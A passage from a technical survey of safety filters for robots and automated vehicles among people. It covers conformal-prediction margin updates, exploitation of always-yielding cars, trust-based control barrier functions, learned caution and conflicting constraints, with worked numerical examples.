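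The robot cannot calculate this addition directly, because the new plan depends on the new radius, which is what it is trying to find. It could search for a radius that works, solving the planning problem again for each candidate. A quicker method uses a second constant, $L$, which limits how much the plan changes per metre of radius. The product $\kappa=\beta L$ is the gain of the whole loop. With $\kappa=0.2$, changing the radius by 1 metre moves the other agent by at most 20 centimetres. The new radius is then large enough if

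$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|.$$

The smallest radius that satisfies this is

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\kappa=0.2$, the current radius is 2 metres, and 1 metre would have been enough for the recorded errors. The first rule then gives a new radius of $(1+0.4)/1.2$, or about 1.17 metres. Shrinking the radius by 0.83 metres could increase the errors by as much as 0.17 metres, so the new radius is just large enough to cover them.

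Now suppose the radius is 1 metre and the errors require 1.5. The second rule gives $(1.5-0.2)/0.8=1.625$ metres. The robot adds the extra 12.5 centimetres because keeping further away also changes its plan, and people might react to that change in a way the predictor misses.

The second rule works only if $\kappa$ is below 1. With $\kappa=1$, every metre added to the radius could add a metre to the errors, and the radius would never become large enough to cover them.

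With the stated confidence, each new radius keeps the robot safe in at least $1-\alpha$ of its runs, even though the robot has never tried the new plan. The first radius must already be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the robot might follow, so the method still starts from something close to a worst-case assumption. Some plan must also satisfy the new radius, and on a narrow path there may be none. The confidence applies to each episode separately, so at 95 per cent a designer should expect up to about one unlucky set of recordings in 20 episodes.

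The radius may also converge. Suppose there is a radius $r^*$ that exactly covers the errors it causes. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from $r^*$ by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. For $\kappa=0.2$ this factor is 0.5, so the distance at least halves each time. Convergence is proved only for $\kappa$ below 1/3, where the factor is below 1. For $\kappa$ between 1/3 and 1, each update is still safe, but the proof does not rule out a radius that keeps fluctuating.

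### Where the gain comes from

The designer has to know $\kappa$, or at least an upper limit on it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for $\beta$ from how strongly each step depends on the one before, but they warn that $\beta$ grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

Suppose a car sets its velocity every tenth of a second, and a difference of 1 metre in its position relative to a pedestrian changes the pedestrian's next step by at most 2 centimetres. For a plan of 50 steps, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 8.5, which means that changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second could move the pedestrian by up to 8.5 metres. For 100 steps, it gives 62. Real pedestrians would probably not move that far, but with numbers like these $\kappa$ easily exceeds 1.

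The practical alternative is to estimate the constants from data. The designer tries a range of radii, measures how much the plans and the other agents' paths differ between them, and uses the largest rate of change found. The guarantee then holds with slightly less confidence, to allow for errors in the estimate. But measuring how people respond to a small radius requires driving with one before the method has established that this is safe. A realistic simulator of their behavior would solve this problem, if one exists.

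### Two simulated tests

In the first test, a car had to get past a pedestrian who moved away more strongly as the car came closer. The predictor left out this reaction by design and assumed the pedestrian would walk straight on. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the pedestrian was supposed to stay inside the predicted region in at least 90 per cent of them.

With the update rules above, the radius shrank from its initial maximum to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the target throughout. With naive recalibration, which sets the next radius to the latest quantile, coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes, probably because the car began far away and barely disturbed the pedestrian. The small errors recorded there led to a small radius, so the car came close and the pedestrian moved out of the region in almost every run. Coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing much.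 Two methods that calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 and also lost nearly all coverage.

This pedestrian moved away from the car, so leaving the predicted region was often harmless. But a pedestrian who hurried across in front of the car would also leave the region, and with coverage near zero, the method no longer gives any assurance in either case.

In the second test, one drone flew among five others. It used a CBF filter that added the safety radius to the required distance. The gain was $\kappa=0.6$, low enough for the updates to be safe but too high for the convergence proof to apply. The factor $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ is then 3, so the general bound allows the distance from $r^*$ to triple at each update.

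The radius still converged, falling from 8 metres to about 1 metre by the fifth update. In the first 200 runs, about 1.31 metres would have been enough, so the rule reduced the radius to $(1.31+4.8)/1.6$, or 3.82 metres. The radius may have converged because the factor in the proof is only $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ when the radius is shrinking, or 0.75 at $\kappa = 0.6$. The stricter limit of 1/3 comes from updates that enlarge the radius, and a drone that starts out very cautious may need few of those.

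All the methods, including naive recalibration, avoided collisions in this test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the ego drone changed its own. The smaller radius helped the ego drone make more progress towards its goal. But the test offers no evidence that the update rules prevent collisions, because none occurred even with naive recalibration.

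### What happens when people learn

The guarantee rests on a fixed response rule. In the model, the other agent's next state is

$$y_{t+1}=f(y_t,x_t,u_t,\nu_t),$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are the robot's state and action and $\nu_t$ stands for the person's unknown intentions. The designer doesn't need to know $f$, but it has to be the same in every episode. A cyclist who swerves when the robot comes within 3 metres is covered, because the swerve is part of $f$. So is a cyclist who brakes harder when the robot drives faster, within the limit set by $\beta$.

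The guarantee does not cover a cyclist who gradually stops braking for the robot, because $f$ itself has changed. Suppose the radius has settled at 1 metre and the robot repeats the same plan month after month. Because the plan doesn't change, the update rule adds nothing to the radius for people's responses. If cyclists have learned that the robot always gives way and now cut in front of it, the prediction errors may reach 1.5 metres. The next recordings will show these larger errors, but only after the robot has driven a whole episode with too small a radius.

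Learning can also be faster than recalibration. In the driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, people changed how they treated an automated car within 36 encounters, while one episode in the drone test took 200 runs. If a robot met the same few commuters every morning, their behaviour could change several times during one episode, and the early recordings would no longer be exchangeable with the late ones.

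A designer could restore the guarantee by adding an allowance for learning. If changes in people's habits could shift the errors by at most 20 centimetres between episodes, the designer would add 20 centimetres to every new radius. This approach requires a limit on how fast people learn, which seems harder to justify than a limit on how strongly they react. Someone who wanted to exploit the robot could also ride calmly while it was recording and wait for the radius to shrink.

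### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but their guarantee applies only at the end. They run the vehicles, compute a new quantile and move part of the way towards it:

$$r_{j+1}=(1-\gamma)\,r_j+\gamma\,q_j,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. They prove that the exact process, without sampling error, converges if its own combined gain is below 1. This gain is the product of two sensitivities, one for how much the distance depends on the vehicles' behaviour and one for how much their behaviour depends on the distance. Once the process has converged, the vehicles' behaviour no longer shifts, so the recordings are exchangeable with future encounters and ordinary conformal prediction applies.

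The rules differ most when the errors have grown:

| Current radius | New quantile | Naive recalibration | Smoothing, $\gamma=0.8$ | Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, $\kappa=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1.2 m | 1.17 m |
| 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.4 m | 1.625 m |

Smoothing has much the same effect as the rule based on $\kappa$ when the radius shrinks, but when the radius has to grow, smoothing gives a value that the latest recordings already show to be too small.

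In the simulation with two vehicles, the process began with no extra distance, and 42.5 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. After the first calibration there were no collisions, but the vehicles were much too cautious. After the second they were not cautious enough. The other vehicle was outside its region 16.6 per cent of the time, above the accepted 15 per cent, and collisions rose to 6.5 per cent. These early rounds are acceptable only in a simulator, not on a street. After the fourth calibration, the other vehicle was outside its region 12.35 per cent of the time and collisions were down to 0.5 per cent. The success rate was 96.5 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a single calibration.

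When there were three vehicles, each one recalibrated, and its update changed the data for the other two. After four rounds, the change between rounds was small enough to meet the stopping rule, and the vehicles were outside their regions 11 per cent of the time, close to the accepted 10 per cent. But when Binny and Dixit let the process continue, the distances began to change again. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. A stopping rule can therefore end the process when the radius has barely changed from one round to the next but has not settled.

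Retraining the predictor in every round as well gave better results, because a predictor trained on the vehicles' current behaviour has less to correct for. With three vehicles, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent, there were no collisions, and 97 per cent of the runs succeeded.

### Margins for a whole team

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the stepwise approach to teams of cooperating robots, which compute their safety margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The errors of robots on the same mission are not independent, since one robot's mistake can disturb the rest. The method therefore uses missions as its samples instead of individual robots. Each mission gives one error for each type of robot, such as the largest error of any drone on the team.

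As before, a new margin must be at least the latest quantile plus a gain times the size of the change. The change now includes the margins of all types of robot, because a ground robot that keeps further away can force a drone to fly differently. The guarantee holds after every update, even before convergence.

In one simulation, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with gains of 9.4 and 10.3. The method still works with gains this far above 1 because a margin can shrink at any gain, but the shrinking is slow. With a gain of 9.4, each update can move the margin at most about a tenth of the way to the new quantile. If the errors have grown beyond the current margin, no new margin satisfies the condition, and the team returns to the cautious margin it started with. The designer has to be sure that this first margin is always safe.

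Cherenson and Panagou tested the method without the parts that deal with interaction. When the robots ignored the shift caused by their own updates, coverage fell below the 90 per cent target, and fewer robots avoided the obstacles after the first update. When each robot accounted for its own update but not for the others', the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth round. With the full method, coverage stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

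The gain is easier to find for a team of robots because the designer knows how they work and can calculate it, which nobody can do for a cyclist. In another simulation, six drones carried a load together, and Cherenson and Panagou calculated gains of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two types from the controllers and the limits on the disturbances. Every response they measured was below the calculated limits.

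### Promising only a long-run average

Some methods avoid assumptions about how other agents respond because they offer a weaker guarantee. They adjust the filter after every observation and guarantee only that the average error rate over a long time stays near a chosen level.

Adaptive conformal inference does this by changing the failure rate that the filter aims for. Let $\alpha$ be the target and $\alpha_t$ the rate used at step $t$. After each step,

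$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 per cent and $\eta=0.05$, every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which makes the filter more cautious, and every success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so the average is drawn towards one miss in ten.

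This is true whatever causes the misses. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from the target by at most $19/T$. After 1,000 steps the share is between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent, even if the other agents have been learning the whole time. After 100 steps it could be as high as 29 per cent.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this rule to decide when a learned filter should switch to its fallback policy. The filter predicts how safe an action is, compares that prediction with its estimate after the next observation, and switches earlier if it has been too optimistic. The result, which they call a soft safety guarantee, limits how often the predictions are wrong by more than expected, as measured against the later estimates. But both come from the same learned function, so if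 its training data did not include a certain danger, the two may agree and both be wrong.

Conformal decision theory adjusts the filter's decisions directly, without building a region around each prediction. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, apply it to a CBF filter by adding a term $s$ to the condition on the predicted motion:

$$\dot{\hat h}+\gamma\hat h+s\ \ge\ 0.$$

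A negative $s$ makes the filter stricter. After each interval, the robot observes how people moved and calculates a loss, which is higher the looser its condition was than the correct one. If the loss is above the designer's target, $s$ decreases; otherwise it increases. The average loss then approaches the target or falls below it for any sequence of behaviour, including hostile behaviour, provided that prediction errors are bounded and the filter can always find a permitted action. Huriot and Sibai state that this does not guarantee collision avoidance.

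The filter was tested by adding a virtual robot to recorded scenes of pedestrians on a university campus. In one scene, the robot collided with pedestrians in 14 video frames without adjustment. With strict targets it had no collisions but took 19.2 seconds to reach its goal instead of 13.9, and with the loosest target it collided in 18 frames. In another scene, adjustment reduced the collision frames from 13 to between 2 and 6. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, so these results show how well the filter copes with prediction errors in general, but not with errors caused by people reacting to the robot.

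An average also doesn't show when the errors happen. Rahaman and colleagues object to adaptive methods because a good average over time does not ensure safety at each moment. With a target of 10 per cent, a robot may make 100 errors in 1,000 steps. If it checks ten times a second, that is 10 seconds out of 100, and they could all come when somebody is right in front of it. People are probably hardest to predict then, because they are reacting to the robot. A cyclist who rides predictably until the last second and then cuts in can collide with the robot without pushing its error rate above the target.

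## Can others exploit a filter that always gives way?

A cyclist who cuts in front of the delivery robot every morning gets to work a little sooner, because the robot always brakes. Other cyclists may notice and start doing the same. If the filter is robust and everyone stays within the limits it assumes, none of them will collide with a moving robot. But real filters rely on approximations, so every encounter carries a small risk, which may be larger when the other person acts aggressively.

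*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) models how drivers respond to a machine that always yields. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people switch to whatever works better for them. In the model, every driver eventually learns to push ahead. Whether that makes the road more dangerous depends on the kind of encounter.

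### A game on a narrow road

A human driver and an automated car meet on a narrow road with gravel at the edges. Each can cooperate or push. The automated car cooperates by using a worst-case filter, which keeps a safety distance that depends on the other car's speed. It pushes by ignoring that distance.

If both cooperate, they slow down and pass each other on the tarmac. If only the human pushes, the filter forces the automated car onto the gravel, where it has to drive even more slowly and might crash. If both push, they stay on the tarmac at full speed. In one version of the game, the driver's rewards are:

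| | Automated car yields | Automated car pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cooperates | 65.51 | 17.93 |
| Driver pushes | 96.80 | −69.23 |

The game is symmetric, so the automated car gets 17.93 when it yields to a driver who pushes. This is a game of chicken, in which each side does better by pushing if the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields.

Each outcome also has a risk, the probability of a crash. Zhang and colleagues assume that drivers ignore this risk, because crashes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability from experience. Any danger that drivers do consider is already part of the reward.

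### Why cooperation falls to zero

Let $p$ be the share of drivers who cooperate, and suppose that automated cars always yield. A driver who cooperates gets $R_{CC}=65.51$, and one who pushes gets $R_{DC}=96.80$. The first letter stands for the driver's choice and the second for the car's, with $D$ (for "defect") meaning push. Under the replicator rule, a standard model of imitation, $p$ changes according to how well cooperators do compared with the average driver:

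$$\dot p=p\big(R_{CC}-[\,pR_{CC}+(1-p)R_{DC}\,]\big)=-p(1-p)(R_{DC}-R_{CC}).$$

The right-hand side is negative as long as some drivers cooperate and others push, so $p$ falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues also consider two other rules, in which drivers either move towards any choice that beats the average or compare the two choices directly. They prove that cooperation dies out under any mixture of the three rules.

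The result depends on pushing being more rewarding than cooperating when the other car yields, and on drivers having enough encounters to be sure that it always will. The size of the reward affects the speed of the change but not its end point.

### Exploitation can raise or lower the risk

Once every driver pushes and every automated car yields, the risk is the one for that pair of choices. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four types of encounter, each with an example from traffic:

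| Type | Example | Risk if both cooperate | Risk if the driver pushes and the car yields | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intersection with stop signs | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | +40% |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | −9% |
| C | Lane change | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | +26% |
| D | Lane change at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | −23% |

A filter that always yields therefore becomes less safe in types A and C as drivers learn. If 90 per cent of drivers cooperate at first, the average risk in type A rises from about 0.00081 to 0.00109.

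In type B, a driver who pushes quickly decides who goes first, so both cars spend less time under the rocks. In type D, slowing down among fast traffic can cause a crash, so it is safer if only one of the two cars slows down. Exploitation is still unfair to the automated car's passengers, whose reward drops from 56.13 to 49.87 in type D, but it reduces the risk for everyone there.

The effect on traffic also varies. In type A, the combined reward of both cars falls from 131 to about 115 when drivers start to push. In type C, it rises from about 121 to 136, so traffic flows better even though it is more dangerous.

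These risks come from simulations of the narrow road with altered settings, not from crash records. One crash in about 900 encounters would be far too many for a real stop sign. The figures show that exploitation can increase or reduce safety, but not how common each type is on real roads.

### Machines that sometimes refuse to yield

Zhang and colleagues propose that automated cars should yield less often, so that pushing stops paying. Suppose they yield in a share $q$ of encounters. Drivers do equally well by pushing and cooperating when $q$ equals

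$$L=\frac{R_{CD}-R_{DD}}{(R_{CD}-R_{DD})+(R_{DC}-R_{CC})}.$$

In type A this is $87.16/118.45$, or about 0.74. If the cars yield more often than that, more drivers push. If they yield less often, more drivers cooperate. The rule therefore adjusts $q$ to the drivers' behaviour:

$$q=L-G\,(p^*-p),$$

where $p^*$ is the share of cooperative drivers the designer wants and $G$ is a positive constant. When too few drivers cooperate, the cars yield less, and when enough of them do, the cars yield at the rate $L$ and drivers have no reason to change.

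In type A, the best result under this rule has every driver cooperating while the cars still push in 26 per cent of encounters. The risk is 0.00086, about a fifth lower than with cars that always yield, and the combined reward is 127 instead of 115.

In type C, the rule hardly helps. A driver gets 40.31 if both push and 40.79 by backing down, so the threat of a car that refuses to yield deters almost nobody. Because $L$ is only 0.014, the cars would have to push in nearly 99 per cent of encounters to keep drivers cooperative, and the risk would fall by about 0.3 per cent. In type D, the best policy is to keep yielding.

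The change could also be dangerous while it is happening. Suppose half the drivers in type A push when the cars adopt the rule with $G=1$. The cars then yield in only 24 per cent of encounters, and in many encounters both cars push. The average risk is about 0.00120, compared with 0.00094 if the cars had kept yielding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early effects can matter for safety, but leave measuring them to future work.

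The rule also needs information that a real fleet may not have. The designer has to know the rewards and risks, and the cars have to know what share of drivers cooperates. The model assumes that these rewards and risks stay constant and that nobody changes their mind during an encounter. It also leaves out intermediate behaviour, such as edging forward to see what the other driver does.

The most serious problem for a safety filter is that pushing means ignoring the safety distance. A car that follows this rule gives up its worst-case guarantee in a quarter of type A encounters. It could instead drive more assertively and keep emergency braking as a last resort, as Waymo's cars seem to do. But the threat is then less credible, because drivers like Rojas know the car will stop in the end.

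### Do people exploit cautious machines?

Zhang and colleagues cite two experiments to support their assumption that people act out of self-interest. In one, Shirado and Christakis added preprogrammed bots to a network of people to see which bots encouraged cooperation. People exploited the bots that always cooperated, and most eventually stopped cooperating. In the other, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people were especially unwilling to cooperate once they realised their partner was a machine.

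These were cooperation games, where nobody risked being hit by a car. The evidence from streets is weaker and more mixed. Rojas and the three pedestrians who tested the passenger's handle knowingly relied on a protection that would stop the vehicle, but pedestrians usually stepped aside for delivery robots. The drivers studied by Sagheb and colleagues learned to push past a car trying to slow them down, which is almost the opposite of a car that always yields.

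Some people clearly take advantage of a machine that gives way, but none of this evidence supports the much stronger prediction that everyone eventually will. The model leaves out courtesy and habit, and many drivers will wait their turn at a stop sign even when they could get away with going first. Still, even if most drivers keep cooperating, a few regular exploiters may be enough to delay a robot every day.

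### Trust as a setting of the filter

A filter could become stricter with agents that push and more relaxed with agents that cooperate. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) does this by adjusting the gain $\gamma$ in the CBF condition $\dot h+\gamma h\ge 0$. Each robot keeps a separate gain for each neighbour, and a larger gain allows the two to approach each other faster.

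The robot works out how easily its own best action would satisfy the condition, given how the neighbour is moving. It turns this margin into a score $s_m$ between 0 and 1. A second score, $s_\theta$, compares the neighbour's direction with the direction the robot expected, and is higher when the neighbour turns further aside than expected. If the robot has no expectation, it can assume that the neighbour is heading straight for it, and its trust will grow if that turns out to be wrong.

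With $\bar s$ for the lowest acceptable margin score, trust $\rho$ and the change in the gain are

$$\rho=\begin{cases}(s_m-\bar s)\,s_\theta & \text{if } s_m\ge\bar s\\ (s_m-\bar s)(1-s_\theta) & \text{if } s_m<\bar s,\end{cases}\qquad \dot\gamma=f(\rho),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Suppose $\bar s$ is 0.5. A cyclist who leaves plenty of room and turns away might score 0.9 and 0.8. Trust is then 0.32, and the filter relaxes. A cyclist who rides at the robot might score 0.2 and 0.3, which gives a trust of −0.21, and the filter becomes stricter.

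Changing the gain does not by itself break the guarantee. The earlier argument for a constant gain now gives

$$h(t)\ \ge\ h(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t\gamma(s)\,ds\Big),$$

which stays positive as long as the gain stays finite. Trust changes how fast the robot may use up its safety margin, but the margin still can't fall below zero. As with a fixed gain, some available action has to satisfy the condition at every moment. The main theorem in the 2022 paper ensures this by assuming motors of unlimited strength.

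In a simulation, three robots had to reach their goals while a fourth chased one of them and two others drove across their path without reacting to the other robots. The three were not told which of the others were dangerous, or even that they could trust each other. They stayed close to their intended routes and arrived on time when they used trust-based gains, but turned far away from their routes and did not arrive when the gain was fixed at its starting value of 0.8.

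Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, extended the method to robots with limited motors. In the same scenario, they gave the fixed filter an advantage by setting its gain according to which robots were harmless, using 2.0 for those and 0.8 for the rest. The robots using it still steered too far away from the others to reach their goals.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

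In that scenario, the chased robot came to trust its pursuer, the only robot trying to hit it. The pursuer's controller made it slow down as it got close, which made it easier to evade. This raised the margin score and made trust positive, so the filter temporarily relaxed towards the pursuer.

The pursuer was not trying to deceive anyone and did not cause a collision. But an opponent who knew the rule could slow down on purpose, wait for the gain to rise, and then accelerate. The harm this does depends on what the trust controls.

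Suppose the delivery robot uses the robust margin $d-4v-v^2/4$ as its barrier function, which allows for cyclists at any speed up to 8 metres per second. At a speed of 2 metres per second and a gap of 10 metres, the robot has a margin of 1 metre. With a gain of 0.5 per second, it must still have at least 37 centimetres of margin two seconds later. If trust has raised the gain to 3 per second, the margin may fall as low as 2.5 millimetres in the same time.

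If the cyclist then rides at the robot at full speed, the robot has to brake hard but still stops in time. The abuse uses up its margin for error. If its sensors overestimate the gap by 20 centimetres, the robot may not stop in time with the relaxed filter, though it still would with the strict one.

The outcome is much worse if trust changes what the filter assumes about the cyclist. Suppose that after weeks of calm riding, the filter assumes the cyclist's top speed is 4 metres per second, so the robot brakes only when the gap has shrunk to 5 metres. If the cyclist rides at 8 metres per second from that moment, they collide 0.53 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at 0.94 metres per second.

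A designer can therefore let the robot's use of the margin depend on trust, but should keep the limits on others' behaviour fixed. Both versions of the trust-based filter roughly follow this principle, because they check the worst motion within a bound that does not depend on trust.

The bound has to be right, though. In their 2022 simulation, Parwana and colleagues assumed that a robot's velocity changes by at most 10 per cent every twentieth of a second. A robot moving at 5 centimetres per second could then gain only half a centimetre per second in that time. An opponent who waits almost motionless and then lunges would break this assumption. The pursuer and the other robots in the simulation all moved smoothly enough to satisfy it.

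Opponents who have earned no trust can also force a strict filter to relax. If they surround the robot, it must keep raising the gain so that some action remains permitted. Parwana and colleagues note that this continues until the margin is gone and a collision is unavoidable.

### Learning how cautious to be

The designer of a trust-based filter has to choose the scores and the function $f$ by hand. Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let a robot learn its gain through reinforcement learning. Their method, ASRL, uses a CBF condition for discrete time steps:

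$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma_t)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0\le\gamma_t\le 1.$$

With $\gamma_t=0.1$, the robot may use up to a tenth of its margin in one step, and with $\gamma_t=1$ it may use all of it. A neural network takes the last five observations as input and outputs both the proposed action and $\gamma_t$, so it can learn, for example, to be more careful with robots that have just failed to give way.

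The robot learns to maximise its reward minus a price $\lambda$ for collisions. After each round of training, ASRL updates the price:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big\{0,\;K_P(c_k-c_{\max})+K_I I_k+K_D(c_k-c_{k-1})\big\},$$

where $c_k$ is the recent collision rate, $c_{\max}$ the tolerated rate and $I_k$ the accumulated excess over that rate. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly the price responds. If collisions are too frequent, the price rises until the robot becomes more careful.

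Berducci and colleagues allowed up to 25% of training episodes to end in a collision. In a task with three to seven robots, the collision rate started above this limit and came down to it. In simulated racing, it started below the limit and rose towards it. The penalty for collisions is low when they are rarer than the limit, so training did little to keep the car safer than the limit required.

Within that limit, the method quickly earned more reward than six other learning methods in the task with several robots. The other methods that kept to the limit performed poorly. In a separate test, Berducci and colleagues kept an existing controller and trained only the gain. This worked better than using a fixed gain or adjusting the gain just enough to keep an action available.

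A car that had trained against two racing opponents could also compete in larger fields. It started at the back with 60 seconds to overtake, and its average finishing position was better than third against up to eight opponents. It also coped with opponents that used driving methods it had not encountered in training, including one that planned several possible paths ahead.

However, none of these opponents learned during an episode. Some kept a distance of 5 or 6 units and others made no allowance for anyone, but each followed the same policy throughout. The rule for choosing the gain is also fixed once training ends, so an opponent could search for behaviour that makes the network choose a high gain and then exploit that gain, much as the pursuer could with the trust score.

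The filter offers only limited protection against exploitation. It predicts that other agents will keep their current velocity, so an opponent that swerves can make an approved action unsafe. Berducci and colleagues acknowledge that ASRL can't guarantee safety in every situation, and instead present the tolerated collision rate as the bound.

### Learning who usually gives way

A robot could also copy the way people share responsibility with each other. Remy and colleagues find the weights in their joint filter by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. If $\ell$ is the total difference between the filter's output and the recorded movements, each correction is

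$$\tilde w\ \leftarrow\ \tilde w-\delta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\tilde w},\qquad w=\text{softmax}(\tilde w),$$

where $\delta$ is a small step size. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. A driver with a low weight does more of the avoiding.

The model was trained on recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. It learned that the slower car usually gave way when the other came from behind at a higher speed. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, either one might go first. The model averaged these side-by-side cases and gave both drivers equal responsibility in all of them, which describes neither outcome well.

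The probabilistic version avoids this averaging. In their follow-up, Remy and colleagues trained it on five minutes of drone recordings from a busy intersection. When one car approached the stop shortly after another, the model initially allowed for either car going first, then gave more responsibility to the later car as that car got closer.

They tested the model by predicting each car's path one second ahead, counting an error of more than 1 metre as a miss. Predictions that assumed every driver accelerated towards an assumed desired speed missed 49.3 per cent of the time. With learned responsibilities, the model missed between 8.7 and 10.1 per cent. A network that predicted the movements directly missed only 1.3 per cent, so responsibility explains much of how drivers adjust to each other but not all of it. One prediction took almost half a second, too slow for a filter that has to check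 several actions a second.

Neither study tested a robot that acts on the learned shares, and such a robot might be easy to exploit. It would learn from the lane-changing data to give way to faster cars, so a driver who wanted to go first could approach it faster.

The shares could also reinforce themselves. Suppose robot 2 in the example of two robots on a line, 2 metres apart, is now a person. If the robot usually slows from 1 metre per second to 0.06 while the person slows only to 0.69, the method infers a weight of 1/4 for the robot and 3/4 for the person. If people then stop slowing down and the robot backs away to compensate, the next set of recordings gives the robot a weight of zero. A model that can tell robots from people would then assign robots all the responsibility for avoiding collisions.

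The shares also come without a safety guarantee, because the filter used to infer them is penalized for violating its safety condition but not prevented from doing so. This is reasonable for describing people, who sometimes do drive too close. A robot would need a separate hard constraint based on how the other person is actually moving. It could then use the learned shares to plan a considerate route. If the other person refused to do their part, the robot would be delayed but still safe, as long as it had room to brake or retreat.

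### Adapting to one opponent can help another

All these methods assume that it is useful to adapt to the agent the robot has just observed. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) tested what happens when a different opponent is learning at the same time. Two agents each controlled part of the same simulated body, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". One earned reward for moving the body forwards and the other for moving it backwards.

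The ego agent first trained against five varied opponents. Meanwhile, the first exploiter, an opponent the ego agent never trained against, learned to beat it. The ego agent then adapted using recordings of ten games against this exploiter. While the ego agent adapted, a second exploiter kept training against it.

Shen and How scored adaptation by how well the ego agent did against the first exploiter, and robustness by how well it did against the second. Two reference methods define 0 and 1 on each scale:

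| What the ego agent trained against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first exploiter itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The practice opponents only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A model of the first exploiter | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| A model kept close to the practice opponents | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

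The agent that relied on a model fitted to the recordings got better against the first exploiter but became very easy for the second to beat. Its negative scores mean it was even more vulnerable than an agent trained directly against the first exploiter. In learning to counter the first exploiter's habits, it had developed new weaknesses that the second could attack.

The remedy is to limit how far the model of the opponent may move away from the practice opponents. With $\Pi$ for that group, the model is the policy

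$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\big[\,D(\Pi,\pi)+\lambda_1 E(\pi)+\lambda_2 F(\pi)\,\big].$$

$D$ measures how different the model is from the group, and $E$ measures how poorly it explains the ten recorded games. $F$ falls as the model plays better against the ego agent, so minimizing it keeps pushing the model to find new weaknesses. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms. In effect, the ego agent starts by assuming a typical strong opponent and revises that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies.

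This preserved half of the swimmer's benefit from adapting and 60 per cent of the ant's. The swimmer was no less robust than when it trained only against the practice opponents, while the ant was about a fifth less robust. But Shen and How chose the constants using results against both exploiters, so these figures may overstate how well the method would work against a new opponent. "Safe" here means hard to exploit, as in the touchdown game, and doesn't refer to avoiding collisions.

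The first exploiter also stopped learning before the recordings began, so the ten games were a representative sample of how it played. A more cunning opponent could deliberately play badly in those games. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to such deception. A cyclist could do the same by riding considerately while the robot is still assessing them.

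## What happens when safety filters conflict?

Each neighbour adds a constraint to a robot's safety filter, so a robot that can move safely beside one cyclist may be unable to do so between two. Several constraints together can cause infeasibility, where no action is permitted and a collision may follow, or deadlock, where every robot is safe but stuck.

### No permitted action

A robot is midway between two others on a line, 2 metres from each, and both are moving toward it at 1 metre per second. Under the CBF rule used earlier, with $\gamma=1$ and a minimum distance of 1 metre, a pair 2 metres apart may close at no more than 0.75 metres per second. The constraint with the left neighbour therefore requires the robot to move right at 0.25 metres per second or more, while the constraint with the right neighbour requires it to move left at least that fast, so no velocity satisfies both.

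Open floor does not help at this moment, because moving sideways does not yet change the robot's distance to either neighbour. The robot could have stepped aside earlier, but its filter did not require it to, because standing still satisfied both constraints as long as both gaps were above 2.41 metres. The filter therefore gives no warning before the gaps fall below that distance, when no action satisfies both constraints.

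If both neighbours had kept to an equal share of the limit, 0.375 metres per second each, the robot in the middle could have stayed where it was.

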